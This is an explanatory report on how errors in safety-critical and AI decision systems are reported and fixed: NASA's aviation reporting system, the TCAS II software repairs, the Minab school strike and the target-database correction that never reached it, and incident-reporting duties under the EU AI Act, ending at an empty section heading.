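The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation, but NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. The ASRS takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Aviation also has a detailed record of how engineers found and repaired two faults in TCAS II, a cockpit system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. TCAS II follows rules written by its designers and doesn't learn from data.

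### Why the reports go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an issue of the ASRS newsletter CALLBACK.

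The FAA set up a reporting programme the following spring. The agency concluded that more people would report if NASA received the reports, because NASA could keep them anonymous (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021). Unlike the FAA, NASA can't fine pilots or suspend their licences. It also bars the report analysts, who include retired controllers and mechanics, from holding a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

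### How a report loses its author

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read every report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and one may phone the reporter to clarify something. Any call has to happen before NASA returns the date-stamped strip as a receipt, because NASA keeps no copy. NASA also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report.

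The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone, but it may learn of the same mistake some other way. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or a suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
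- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip serves as proof of filing. Controllers have a separate programme with its own terms. Reports of accidents or crimes are not confidential, and NASA passes them on with the names attached. It sends accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

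NASA has no power to correct hazards, so when a report describes an urgent one, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an Alert Bulletin to whoever can act. It sends a "For Your Information" notice about less urgent hazards, and discusses some hazards of both kinds in a monthly call with the FAA. By the end of 2023, NASA had issued 7,436 alerts from about 2.07 million reports, or one for every 278.

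One notice in 2023 concerned a holding pattern whose direction differed between pilots' and controllers' charts. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and said the charts should be corrected by 5 October. Another concerned possible problems with the ramp procedures at Charlotte airport, where the airport found that a ramp controller had simply given a crew the wrong instructions. NASA's analysts could not have distinguished these two kinds of error from the reports alone, but they only had to find the organisation that could.

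### What pilots must do when TCAS II gives an instruction

TCAS II tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It first warns the crew about traffic. If a collision still looks likely, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to change or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

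Hart could refuse the fluids that followed a sepsis alert, but pilots have almost no freedom to override TCAS. They must follow an advisory even if a controller tells them to do the opposite or they can see the other aircraft. They may disregard it only if following it would clearly endanger their own aircraft, according to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) in the ACAS II Bulletin from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe.

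The rule is strict because the system calculates each instruction assuming that the pilot who receives it will obey. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, 2006) describes simulations in which TCAS caused near collisions about 40 times as often when the other crew ignored its advisory as when both crews complied.

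A pilot who doubts a collision advisory has to obey it first and report it afterwards. Since March 2010, US operators have had to tell the NTSB about an advisory if a pilot flying on an instrument flight plan had to follow it to avert a substantial risk of collision. They must also report advisories in the airspace between 18,000 and about 60,000 feet. Rosenkrans (2011), in *Declaration of Independence*, writes that the NTSB received about 950 reports in the first year and thought 260 worth a closer look. The NTSB's aviation safety director said that people had reported many advisories that they didn't need to report.

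Airlines also check on their own crews. IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists two questions for them to ask after an advisory: whether the crew filed a report, and whether they responded within the company's limits. But fear of later FAA scrutiny is one reason crews hesitate to follow an advisory, according to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

### The instruction that failed to reverse

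Suppose TCAS instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend, but a controller has just told the first crew to descend. If the first crew follows the controller, both aircraft descend, and the second crew needs a reversal, a new instruction to climb.

Version 7.0 of the software, which came into use in Europe in 2000, could reverse instructions between two TCAS aircraft, but it often did so late or not at all. The first crew's unit kept calculating as if they were climbing, so it did not reverse the instructions. The software also blocked a reversal while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, and two aircraft descending together may stay that close. Only the unit with the lower transponder address could start a reversal.

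EUROCONTROL's analysts identified the fault in early 2000 by studying simulated encounters and drafted a fix, CP112, the same year. Chabert (2004) reports in *SIR Final Report* that CP112 could help in only half of the cases because of the address rule, and that it made matters worse in one class of simulated American encounters.

The first real event on Chabert's list happened near Yaizu, Japan, on 31 January 2001. A controller told the crew of a climbing Boeing 747 to descend just as TCAS issued advisories for them to climb and for the crew of a DC-10 to descend. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10's vapour trail and judged that descending was safer. Both aircraft descended and passed an estimated 130 feet apart. The last-second manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747. The Japanese investigators found that following the climb advisory would have prevented the incident, and that pilots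 can hardly judge another aircraft's motion by eye at that height and speed.

Yaizu is weaker evidence against version 7.0 than EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) suggests. That document names version 7.0's reversal logic as a contributing factor, but according to the later bulletin, both aircraft carried the older version 6.04a, which could reverse an instruction only against an aircraft without TCAS. The event showed that crews did get into this situation, but not how version 7.0 would have behaved in it.

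The collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002 involved version 7.0 of TCAS. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane hit each other, killing all 71 people aboard, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. TCAS had instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb, but the controller had told them to descend. In the transcript published by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, one pilot says "It says 'climb'" and another says "He is guiding us down".

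The BFU concluded that the advisories had followed the system's design and would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had obeyed them. EUROCONTROL then replayed the encounter with CP112, the fix it had drafted two years earlier, and got a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it. So the inquiry confirmed a fault that analysts already knew about. Work done alongside it exposed a related one in encounters where the other aircraft had no TCAS or had it on standby.

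By 2006 analysts knew of 12 such incidents, eight in Europe, three in the United States and the one in Japan. Zeitlin and colleagues write that monitoring programmes found most of them, using onboard recordings, radar, and pilots' and controllers' reports. They don't say how many were found from a pilot's report alone.

### Testing and installing the repair

EUROCONTROL's revised draft, CP112E, checked whether the aircraft was moving against the instruction its pilot had received and, if so, dropped the assumption that the pilot would comply. It also relaxed the 100-foot limit and worked around the address rule.

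Five teams then tested CP112E by running the same simulated encounters with the old and new software and counting the near collisions that each version prevented or caused. A near collision meant that two aircraft were less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. In encounters built to provoke the fault, MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that the new version cut near collisions by 46 percent. The new version made almost no difference when both crews obeyed the warnings.

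The new version could also cause a near collision that the old one would have avoided. Lincoln estimated that keeping the old software was still about seven times as risky as upgrading, unless pilots obeyed about 99 percent of advisories. Recordings around Boston had shown that most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly. Reviewers who separately checked the draft line by line found and corrected a few significant logical errors.

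Version 7.1 included both repairs. Commission Regulation 1332/2011, which SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* dates to 16 December 2011, made that version compulsory in Europe, with a deadline of December 2015 for aircraft already in service. The rule came almost 12 years after the fault was discovered, and the final deadline almost 16 years after.

### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

The second fault was the wording of an advisory. If an aircraft was climbing or descending too fast towards another, version 7.0 announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". The crew had to reduce their vertical speed, but the wording did not specify a reduction, and some pilots increased it. Analysis of recorded and reported events found up to 23 incorrect responses a year, according to a EUROCONTROL bulletin by Drozdowski.

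Pilots probably could not have exposed this fault by themselves. A pilot who climbs faster after hearing "adjust" believes they have obeyed, and does not know there is an error to report unless someone shows them the recording. The same applies to a charge nurse who mistakes a sepsis warning for an order for fluids.

Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which tells the crew to stop climbing or descending immediately. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested both version 7.1 changes on more than eight million simulated encounters based on recorded American flights. In comments to EASA, the European aviation regulator, Boeing objected that levelling off could cause needlessly abrupt manoeuvres and risk injury. It also called the new version's benefit "very arguable" and expected that airlines would have to pay again at the next upgrade. However, a European analysis quoted by FlightGlobal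 put the risk from version 7.0's weaknesses at one mid-air collision over Europe every three years.

| | Missing or late reversal | "Adjust vertical speed" |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence | Simulated encounters, early 2000 | Monitoring of version 7.0 in service, after 2000 |
| Pilots' and controllers' reports | One source among several for the monitoring teams | Used together with recordings |
| Recorded data | Radar and onboard recordings helped reveal most of the 12 known incidents | Showed what pilots did after hearing the phrase |
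| Accident inquiries | The Überlingen inquiry confirmed the fault and the value of a repair | No accident features in EUROCONTROL's account |
| Time to the European rule | Almost 12 years | Up to about 11 years from version 7.0's introduction |

The accidents sped up a change in the instructions to pilots. Before them, international rules did not state clearly whether pilots should follow an advisory or a controller when the two conflicted. In a report dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen, Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission recommended that the advisory take priority, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The rules now require pilots to follow the advisory.

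### Why voluntary reports cannot give an error rate

If pilots send 100 reports of false warnings, they may have seen 200 and reported half, or seen 2,000 and reported one in 20. The number of reports depends on how often pilots fly, how often the system fails and how willing pilots are to report failures, and the count alone isn't enough to separate these factors.

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the 39 percent drop doesn't show that flying became safer. *TCAS 2, Genie Out Of The Bottle?* (Mellone, 1993) found that reports about TCAS rose from 39 in 1990 to 851 in 1991 and 1,092 in 1992, but airlines were installing the system in those years. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation filed 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June, and the foundation's *ASAP Mid Year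 Safety Review* (2025) lists the season, better safety and lower participation as possible reasons.

The mix of reporters also affects the results. About 93 percent of Mellone's reports came from pilots, who liked TCAS, and 7 percent from controllers, many of whom thought it disruptive. In a random sample of 170 reports, 94 stated or implied that TCAS had improved safety, but Mellone warned that this result was undoubtedly influenced by how few reports came from controllers. The waiver probably skews the mix further, since it gives pilots a personal reason to report only when they may have broken a rule.

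The reports were more useful for explaining how TCAS went wrong. Some crews described advisories caused by a transponder sending a false altitude, and others described advisories caused by an aircraft climbing very fast towards its assigned level. Anyone fixing the system needs these details, whether the problem is common or rare.

Estimating a rate requires a known number of flight hours in which someone has looked for every event. Zeitlin and colleagues had this for one European airline, whose aircraft met the reversal fault twice in 14 months of flying about 30,190 hours a month. That is two events in 422,660 hours, or 4.7 per million hours. With so few events, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.57 to 17 per million. Over Europe's 12.5 million flight hours a year, that range is equivalent to about seven to 210 events a year. Even the lowest figure was enough to show that the 12 known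 incidents were a small part of the total. A hospital could make a similar estimate by auditing cases that nobody reported.

### An AI error in the control room

Gaube and colleagues describe how reports about AI would be passed on in air traffic control, as a worked example of a general framework rather than a study of one control centre. The AI in their example predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of conflicts between aircraft and recommends new flight paths.

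Suppose the system recommends a turn that resolves one conflict but creates another, a failure that Gaube and colleagues list. The controller can accept the advice, change it, override it, or check with a pilot or supervisor. If the risk seems serious, the controller can temporarily switch off that function and work manually. The controller can also call technical support or log the case for later study.

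The supervisor asks whether controllers in other sectors have had the same problem, then passes the incident to the design, management, safety and legal teams. Safety engineers look for the cause and turn the controllers' complaint into a technical specification. Developers study the logs, including the intermediate calculations and the recommendations that controllers rejected, and may retrain the model. The organisation tells the regulator if necessary. A changed system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it. The teams then tell controllers what has changed.

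This route avoids two of the problems in Allegheny County, where screeners saw a score without its inputs and the software kept too few of its intermediate calculations. It also counts AI errors that did not lead to an incident. Its weak point is that reports pass through the supervisor, who has authority over the controller. If the controller accepted a bad recommendation and two aircraft came too close, a confidential channel outside the organisation would be a useful second route.

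### What would work for AI advice elsewhere

An independent recipient is the easiest feature to copy, and ECRI already fills that role for hospital AI. The waiver is harder to copy because the FAA controls the fines and suspensions it promises not to impose on pilots, whereas a doctor may face penalties from an employer, a licensing board and a court. A hospital could still promise not to discipline staff for inadvertent mistakes they report within 10 days. If it copied the FAA's exceptions, the promise would not cover mistakes that seriously harmed a patient, so it would mainly encourage reports of near misses.

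Anonymity makes AI errors harder to trace, a problem that aviation largely avoids. Investigators can no longer match a report to the exact case once ASRS has destroyed the original, but for TCAS, radar and onboard recordings supplied the missing details. A body that collects AI reports should remove the reporter's name but keep a link to the system's log. On a small ward, the time of the logged case may be enough to reveal who was on duty, so the employer should not hold that link.

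Developers can also copy the method of replaying the same cases with the old and new software, as long as someone has saved the inputs. The results will be harder to score. Radar data show whether two aircraft came within 100 feet, but deciding whether an AI's diagnosis was wrong may take a panel of specialists or months of waiting.

Aviation's main advantage is that many aircraft run the same few versions of one certified system. Analysts could link 12 incidents from three parts of the world because all 12 involved the same logic. Hospitals use many different AI tools, and two hospitals may run the same product with different settings. Twelve reports about 12 different tools would reveal no pattern, so pooling reports should work best for widely sold products.

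The duty to obey a collision warning should not be extended beyond aviation. It makes sense for TCAS because crews have seconds to act, the two aircraft's instructions depend on each other, and simulations show that obeying is safer. None of these reasons applies to a risk score for a child or a patient, and forbidding staff to override such scores would remove a protection that worked in Allegheny.

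AI suppliers can update a model hosted on their own servers in a day, without waiting, as aviation must, for a new rule or for work on thousands of aircraft. But if EUROCONTROL had installed its first draft that quickly, it would have left half of the cases unfixed and made some others worse. When bad advice could injure someone, it is reasonable to spend a few weeks testing a correction on recorded cases, and the operator can switch off the faulty function in the meantime.

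## The Minab school strike: a correction that did not reach the target database

Engineers took years to repair TCAS II, but they knew which software to change once analysts had found the fault. An error report about a school in Minab, southern Iran, reportedly did not reach the faulty data. In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noted that a supposed naval site appeared to have become a school, but the note was in a tool with no connection to the database from which the US military develops its targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

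The analyst's 2019 note was meant to correct source data, years before any AI system suggested the site as a target, so it was not an error report in the usual sense. But an AI system can repeat a mistake in every suggestion it bases on a wrong record, and an operator who reports one of those suggestions needs someone to change that same record.

### What officials have said

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, and that Minab's prosecutor counted 156. KEYT reported that Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

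The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command (CENTCOM), which directed the war, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. He also called the inquiry "complex" because, he said, the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Archived copies of the school's website place it beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made", but on 24 June he also said, "I don't think it was us."

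Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. The mission concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective. US officials never answered the mission's requests for information, so it had no American explanation of how the school became a target.

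A US general from outside CENTCOM ran a separate military inquiry and submitted the findings in April, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By 23 October, the Pentagon had not published them or announced a release date, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections.

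Only unnamed sources have described what went wrong inside the military, mainly to the Los Angeles Times, CNN and Bloomberg. Twenty-five senators repeated several of these accounts in a July letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), but they cited press reports, so the letter does not independently confirm them.

### Where the correction went

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the IRGC base as a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The target database kept listing the building as a naval facility.

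The Los Angeles Times gives the fullest account of the 2019 note, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. The analyst flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool, but the information never reached commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. Staff reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated its entry.

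Those later reviews are harder to explain than the note's failure to reach the target database. The reviewers may not have seen the note, or may have had no authority to edit the entry, and the press accounts don't establish which. Such reviews can even do harm, because if a system records that someone looked at an entry but not what they checked, an old description will appear to have been confirmed recently.

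The authoritative database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both MIDB and its automated replacement, MARS, which is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, flagged long-standing deficiencies in the system. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

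Commanders may also have had a more general warning shortly before the war. According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was out of date, and had bypassed those warnings for "expediency". Unlike the 2019 note, these messages reportedly reached people who could have ordered another check. But a warning about the whole list would not have identified which site to remove, as the analyst's note did.

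### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence so that staff can plan strikes in one program. It can suggest targets and help rank them, and it uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets within Maven on the first day of the war.

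The first accounts of the strike played down AI's part. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the strike probably reflected a common human error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar account from former officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and that a fixed compound like the one in Minab would probably have come from a list the US had compiled over decades.

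Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven. People involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC site, and that Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted the recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, and Pentagon officials say that human commanders make those decisions. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own view, not a finding of the inquiry.

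Both accounts can be true. Analysts could have put the compound on a list years ago, and Maven could have drawn on the same records to recommend it in 2026. Maven would then have repeated an existing error, and the compound might well have been a target without Maven. The recommendation could still have done damage by making an old label look like a new judgement, which people might have trusted too readily because of automation bias. It would help to know whether Maven displayed the date when someone had last verified the site, but that information isn't in any of these accounts.

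### Old images, skipped checks and missing staff

Old imagery is part of the explanation. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images. Those images would date from about 2019, roughly three years after the fence went up, so they should have shown it. Reviewers may still have missed it because, as Albergotti's sources suggest, someone who doesn't compare a picture with an older one has little reason to notice a new wall. An internet search might have worked better, since the school had a website and, according to Reuters, appeared in Iranian business listings.

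Someone may also have skipped a check. US doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally look over each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours and send anything odd for a computer comparison of satellite images. They did not know whether anyone had requested that comparison in this case.

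Other accounts point to a shortage of people. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the school before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

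Staff shortages would be a more convincing explanation if the checks had been very slow. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to compare one site with recent images and public listings. Six analysts working twelve-hour days could then check 1,000 sites in two weeks, and the administration spent weeks planning the war, according to the senators' letter. Unless the list changed late or each check took far longer than an hour, CENTCOM could probably have staffed the checks if it had made them a priority.

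These explanations are compatible, since any one of the checks might have caught the error. But each check required somebody to notice the school again. If the 2019 note had changed the entry, the database would have listed the building as a school in 2026, even if reviewers had missed the fence, skipped the vetting and trusted Maven completely.

### What a correction needs after someone writes it

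The analyst's note was correct and was written years before the strike, but it was stored in a system where nobody used it to change the target data. To prevent a repeat, a military has to ensure that someone acknowledges each correction, that someone is responsible for acting on it, and that it reaches the target database.

Whoever maintains the faulty entry should acknowledge the correction and say whether they have accepted it, rejected it or not yet decided. A message that the tool has saved the note is not enough, because it can leave an analyst believing that nothing more needs to be done. If no decision arrives within a set time, the correction should go automatically to someone more senior.

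Ownership means that a named office has the duty to decide and the power to edit the entry. Deciding may take weeks if it requires new images, so the owner also needs a quick way to mark an entry as disputed. Planning software could then block a disputed site from strike lists until someone had checked it. A mistaken dispute would usually cause a delay, though in wartime that could mean losing a real target.

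Propagation is the spread of the correction to every copy of the data. If planners export a strike list on Sunday and the owner corrects the database on Monday, the list still contains the old label. Each list therefore has to record the entries and versions it came from, so that a change can trigger a warning to everyone who holds a copy. The owner can check that the correction arrived by looking up the site in the planning software. Investigators' findings have to spread as well. CNN's sources said that CENTCOM gave only a few officers access to the inquiry's interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them.

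A broken route also changes when a report is worth sending. In the earlier example, a report of a real error saved 60 minutes and an unnecessary report wasted 20. If the recipient can act on only one report in four, an operator who correctly reports four errors saves 60 minutes with one report and wastes 60 on the other three, so even an operator who is certain of an error only breaks even on average. With lives at stake, the note about Minab was worth writing even if its chance of success was much smaller, but repairing the route would do more good than asking analysts for more notes.

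CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened its reviews of planned targets. These changes might well have revealed that the target was a school.

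Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst drops the site from one strike list, the next planner will see the same wrong entry unless someone also edits the database. Letting the software make the edit itself would be risky, because an enemy could plant false listings to make a military base look like a school. It would be better for each flag to open a correction request with the entry's owner.

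### Who in the military should hear about AI errors

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes that military units appoint responsible-AI officers. These officers would teach colleagues about AI, report incidents to a higher authority, and document both system flaws and users' mistakes. CSET models the role on the armed services' existing procedures for reporting accidents.

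An officer in this role at CENTCOM in February 2026 could have collected staff's doubts about the data behind Maven's recommendations and seen that they had a common cause. In 2019, the same officer might never have heard about the analyst's note, because it was about a building, not an AI system. The job should therefore cover errors in the data that AI systems use, and the officer needs direct contact with the people who maintain that data. Reporting to a higher authority is too slow if that authority then has to find the owner of the entry.

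The officer would also belong to the chain of command that the reports might embarrass. In June 2025, a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. A source told CNN that the White House and the defense secretary were upset with the agency's leaders. Its director, Jeffrey Kruse, then lost his post. Staff who remember that may hesitate to report an error in a major operation. A second, confidential reporting route, like the one American pilots have, would help, but the people running it would need clearance to read classified reports.

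In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets to a person. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to this software. The extended directive would make one named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets and require operators to review every such target carefully. It would also require the Pentagon to keep logs that people can read and audit.

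The logs would give an investigator the input and the suggestion, which are often missing from error reports. But the memo doesn't recommend a channel for operators' reports, a gap that CSET's proposal would fill. The Yeshiva World's account of the changes since Minab mentions neither responsible-AI officers nor a revised directive, though an article about software and targeting procedures could easily leave out both.

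Rosen and Anderson-Samways also point to the defence act for fiscal year 2026, under which a Pentagon team is to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Such assessments may find models that misread good data, but they are unlikely to find a wrong entry in a target database, because a model that repeats the entry accurately will appear to work correctly.

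## The EU AI Act: from the user's organisation to the provider and the authorities

The analyst's warning about the school in Minab never reached the target database. The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems, but for many civilian ones it legally requires organisations to pass on such a warning. It contains much less about the person who first notices the error.

The duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps a lender decide who gets a loan. Annex III of the Act lists such uses. Annex I covers products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, and AI in these products can also count as high-risk.

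### From the overseer to the provider

Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The list does not include reporting errors, so a system with an override button but no way to report a wrong output could apparently comply.

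Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Where relevant, it must also pass what it learns to the provider.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use. Deployers are one source of that data. The provider can use reports of wrong scores that harmed nobody, so most error reports would fall under this article. But Article 72 doesn't require the provider to reply to a deployer.

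### Two triggers for telling the authorities

One trigger for reporting under Article 26 is that a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must then, "without undue delay", inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale), and suspend use. A risk here means a potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable for the system's purpose, so the duty can begin before anyone has been harmed.

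The other trigger is a serious incident, which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 of the EU AI Act also requires the provider to report, normally as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Each type of incident has a final deadline.

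| Serious incident | Provider's final deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link between the AI system and the death. It can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

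The report normally goes to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. Since July 2026, the Act has made an exception for some systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. For example, a company that sells a CV-sorting tool based on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that releases a retrained model before doing so could therefore break the law while trying to fix the fault. The authority has seven days from the provider's report to take appropriate measures.

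If the deployer can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead, with the necessary changes. Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend use only if it has reason to think the system may present a risk, but a serious incident is usually good reason to suspect a continuing risk as well.

### The Commission's draft guidance

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

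The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets the deployer's duty to inform "immediately" as meaning within 24 hours. It would also treat a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. This second reading seems harsh, because a deployer that wrote on Friday evening could be responsible on Saturday night for investigating software it can't open. The Commission left a blank after this condition, so it may have meant to add others.

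The draft also narrows the definition of a serious incident. The Act sets no minimum size for infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but the Commission would count only those that interfere significantly with such rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender.

The Commission would also leave out incidents caused by users' unexpected mistakes, whereas American device rules include user error. It will be hard to decide whether to leave out an incident when a confusing display contributed to the mistake.

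### A wrong score in a hiring tool

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a tool that scores CVs out of 100, and its recruiters normally reject anyone below 50. Assume that all four articles already apply to the tool.

On day 1, a recruiter opens the CV of a woman who has managed shops for nine years and sees a score of 31. The recruiter invites her to an interview anyway, which Article 14 requires the tool to allow. The chain has had a duty to monitor the tool since it started using it. It probably has no reason to contact an authority about one odd score, but it could already ask the supplier for an explanation.

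On day 5, two colleagues mention similar scores, and the human resources team notices that all three applicants had listed maternity leave. Under EU equality law, less favourable treatment related to maternity leave is sex discrimination. The chain now arguably has reason to consider that the tool presents a risk, though lawyers could disagree about whether three cases are enough. If it does have reason, it must inform the supplier and the authority without undue delay and stop using the tool.

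By day 12, the team has checked the past six months. Ninety applicants had listed maternity leave, and recruiters had rejected 70 of them after low scores. When the team removes the leave from those 70 CVs and scores them again, 40 now score above 50. This is strong evidence that the tool lowered scores because of the leave itself, so this is probably a serious incident.

On the Commission's reading, the chain must inform the supplier by day 13 and then inform any importer or distributor and the authority. If the chain writes on day 12 and the supplier first becomes aware of the incident that day, the supplier must report by day 27, or earlier if it confirms the link sooner. If the supplier has not answered by day 13, the chain must take over the reporting.

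The chain shouldn't wait for proof of scale before reporting, even though the supplier might object that 40 applicants at one employer are not a "large scale". Only the supplier can easily find out whether its other customers have the same problem. Under the risk trigger, the chain already had to tell both the supplier and the authority about the suspected fault, so adding the new evidence takes little extra work.

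### What the employer has to decide

Article 26 doesn't specify whom the recruiter should tell or how sure she should be. Both triggers depend on what the deployer has reason to consider or has identified, but the Act doesn't specify when one recruiter's knowledge counts as knowledge held by the chain. In the United States, by contrast, a hospital's deadline for reporting an event involving a device starts when its medical staff learn of the event.

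If the three recruiters had corrected their own cases and told no one, nobody would have connected the scores. The chain might then never have met either trigger for external reporting, although failing to notice the problem could itself breach its duty to monitor. An employer that makes it hard for staff to report problems will tend to find fewer of those it would have to report externally.

Recruiters should therefore report even doubts that are far too weak to justify suspending the tool, so that the human resources team can consider them together before it applies the legal test.

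Someone on that team needs an emergency contact at the supplier and the authority to suspend the tool. The chain can include the contact and a deadline for replies in its purchase contract.

A recruiter who gets no response inside the chain can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, which gives this right to anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches. But a wrong score is not necessarily a breach, so these rights are a poor substitute for an internal channel.

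### Which duties apply now

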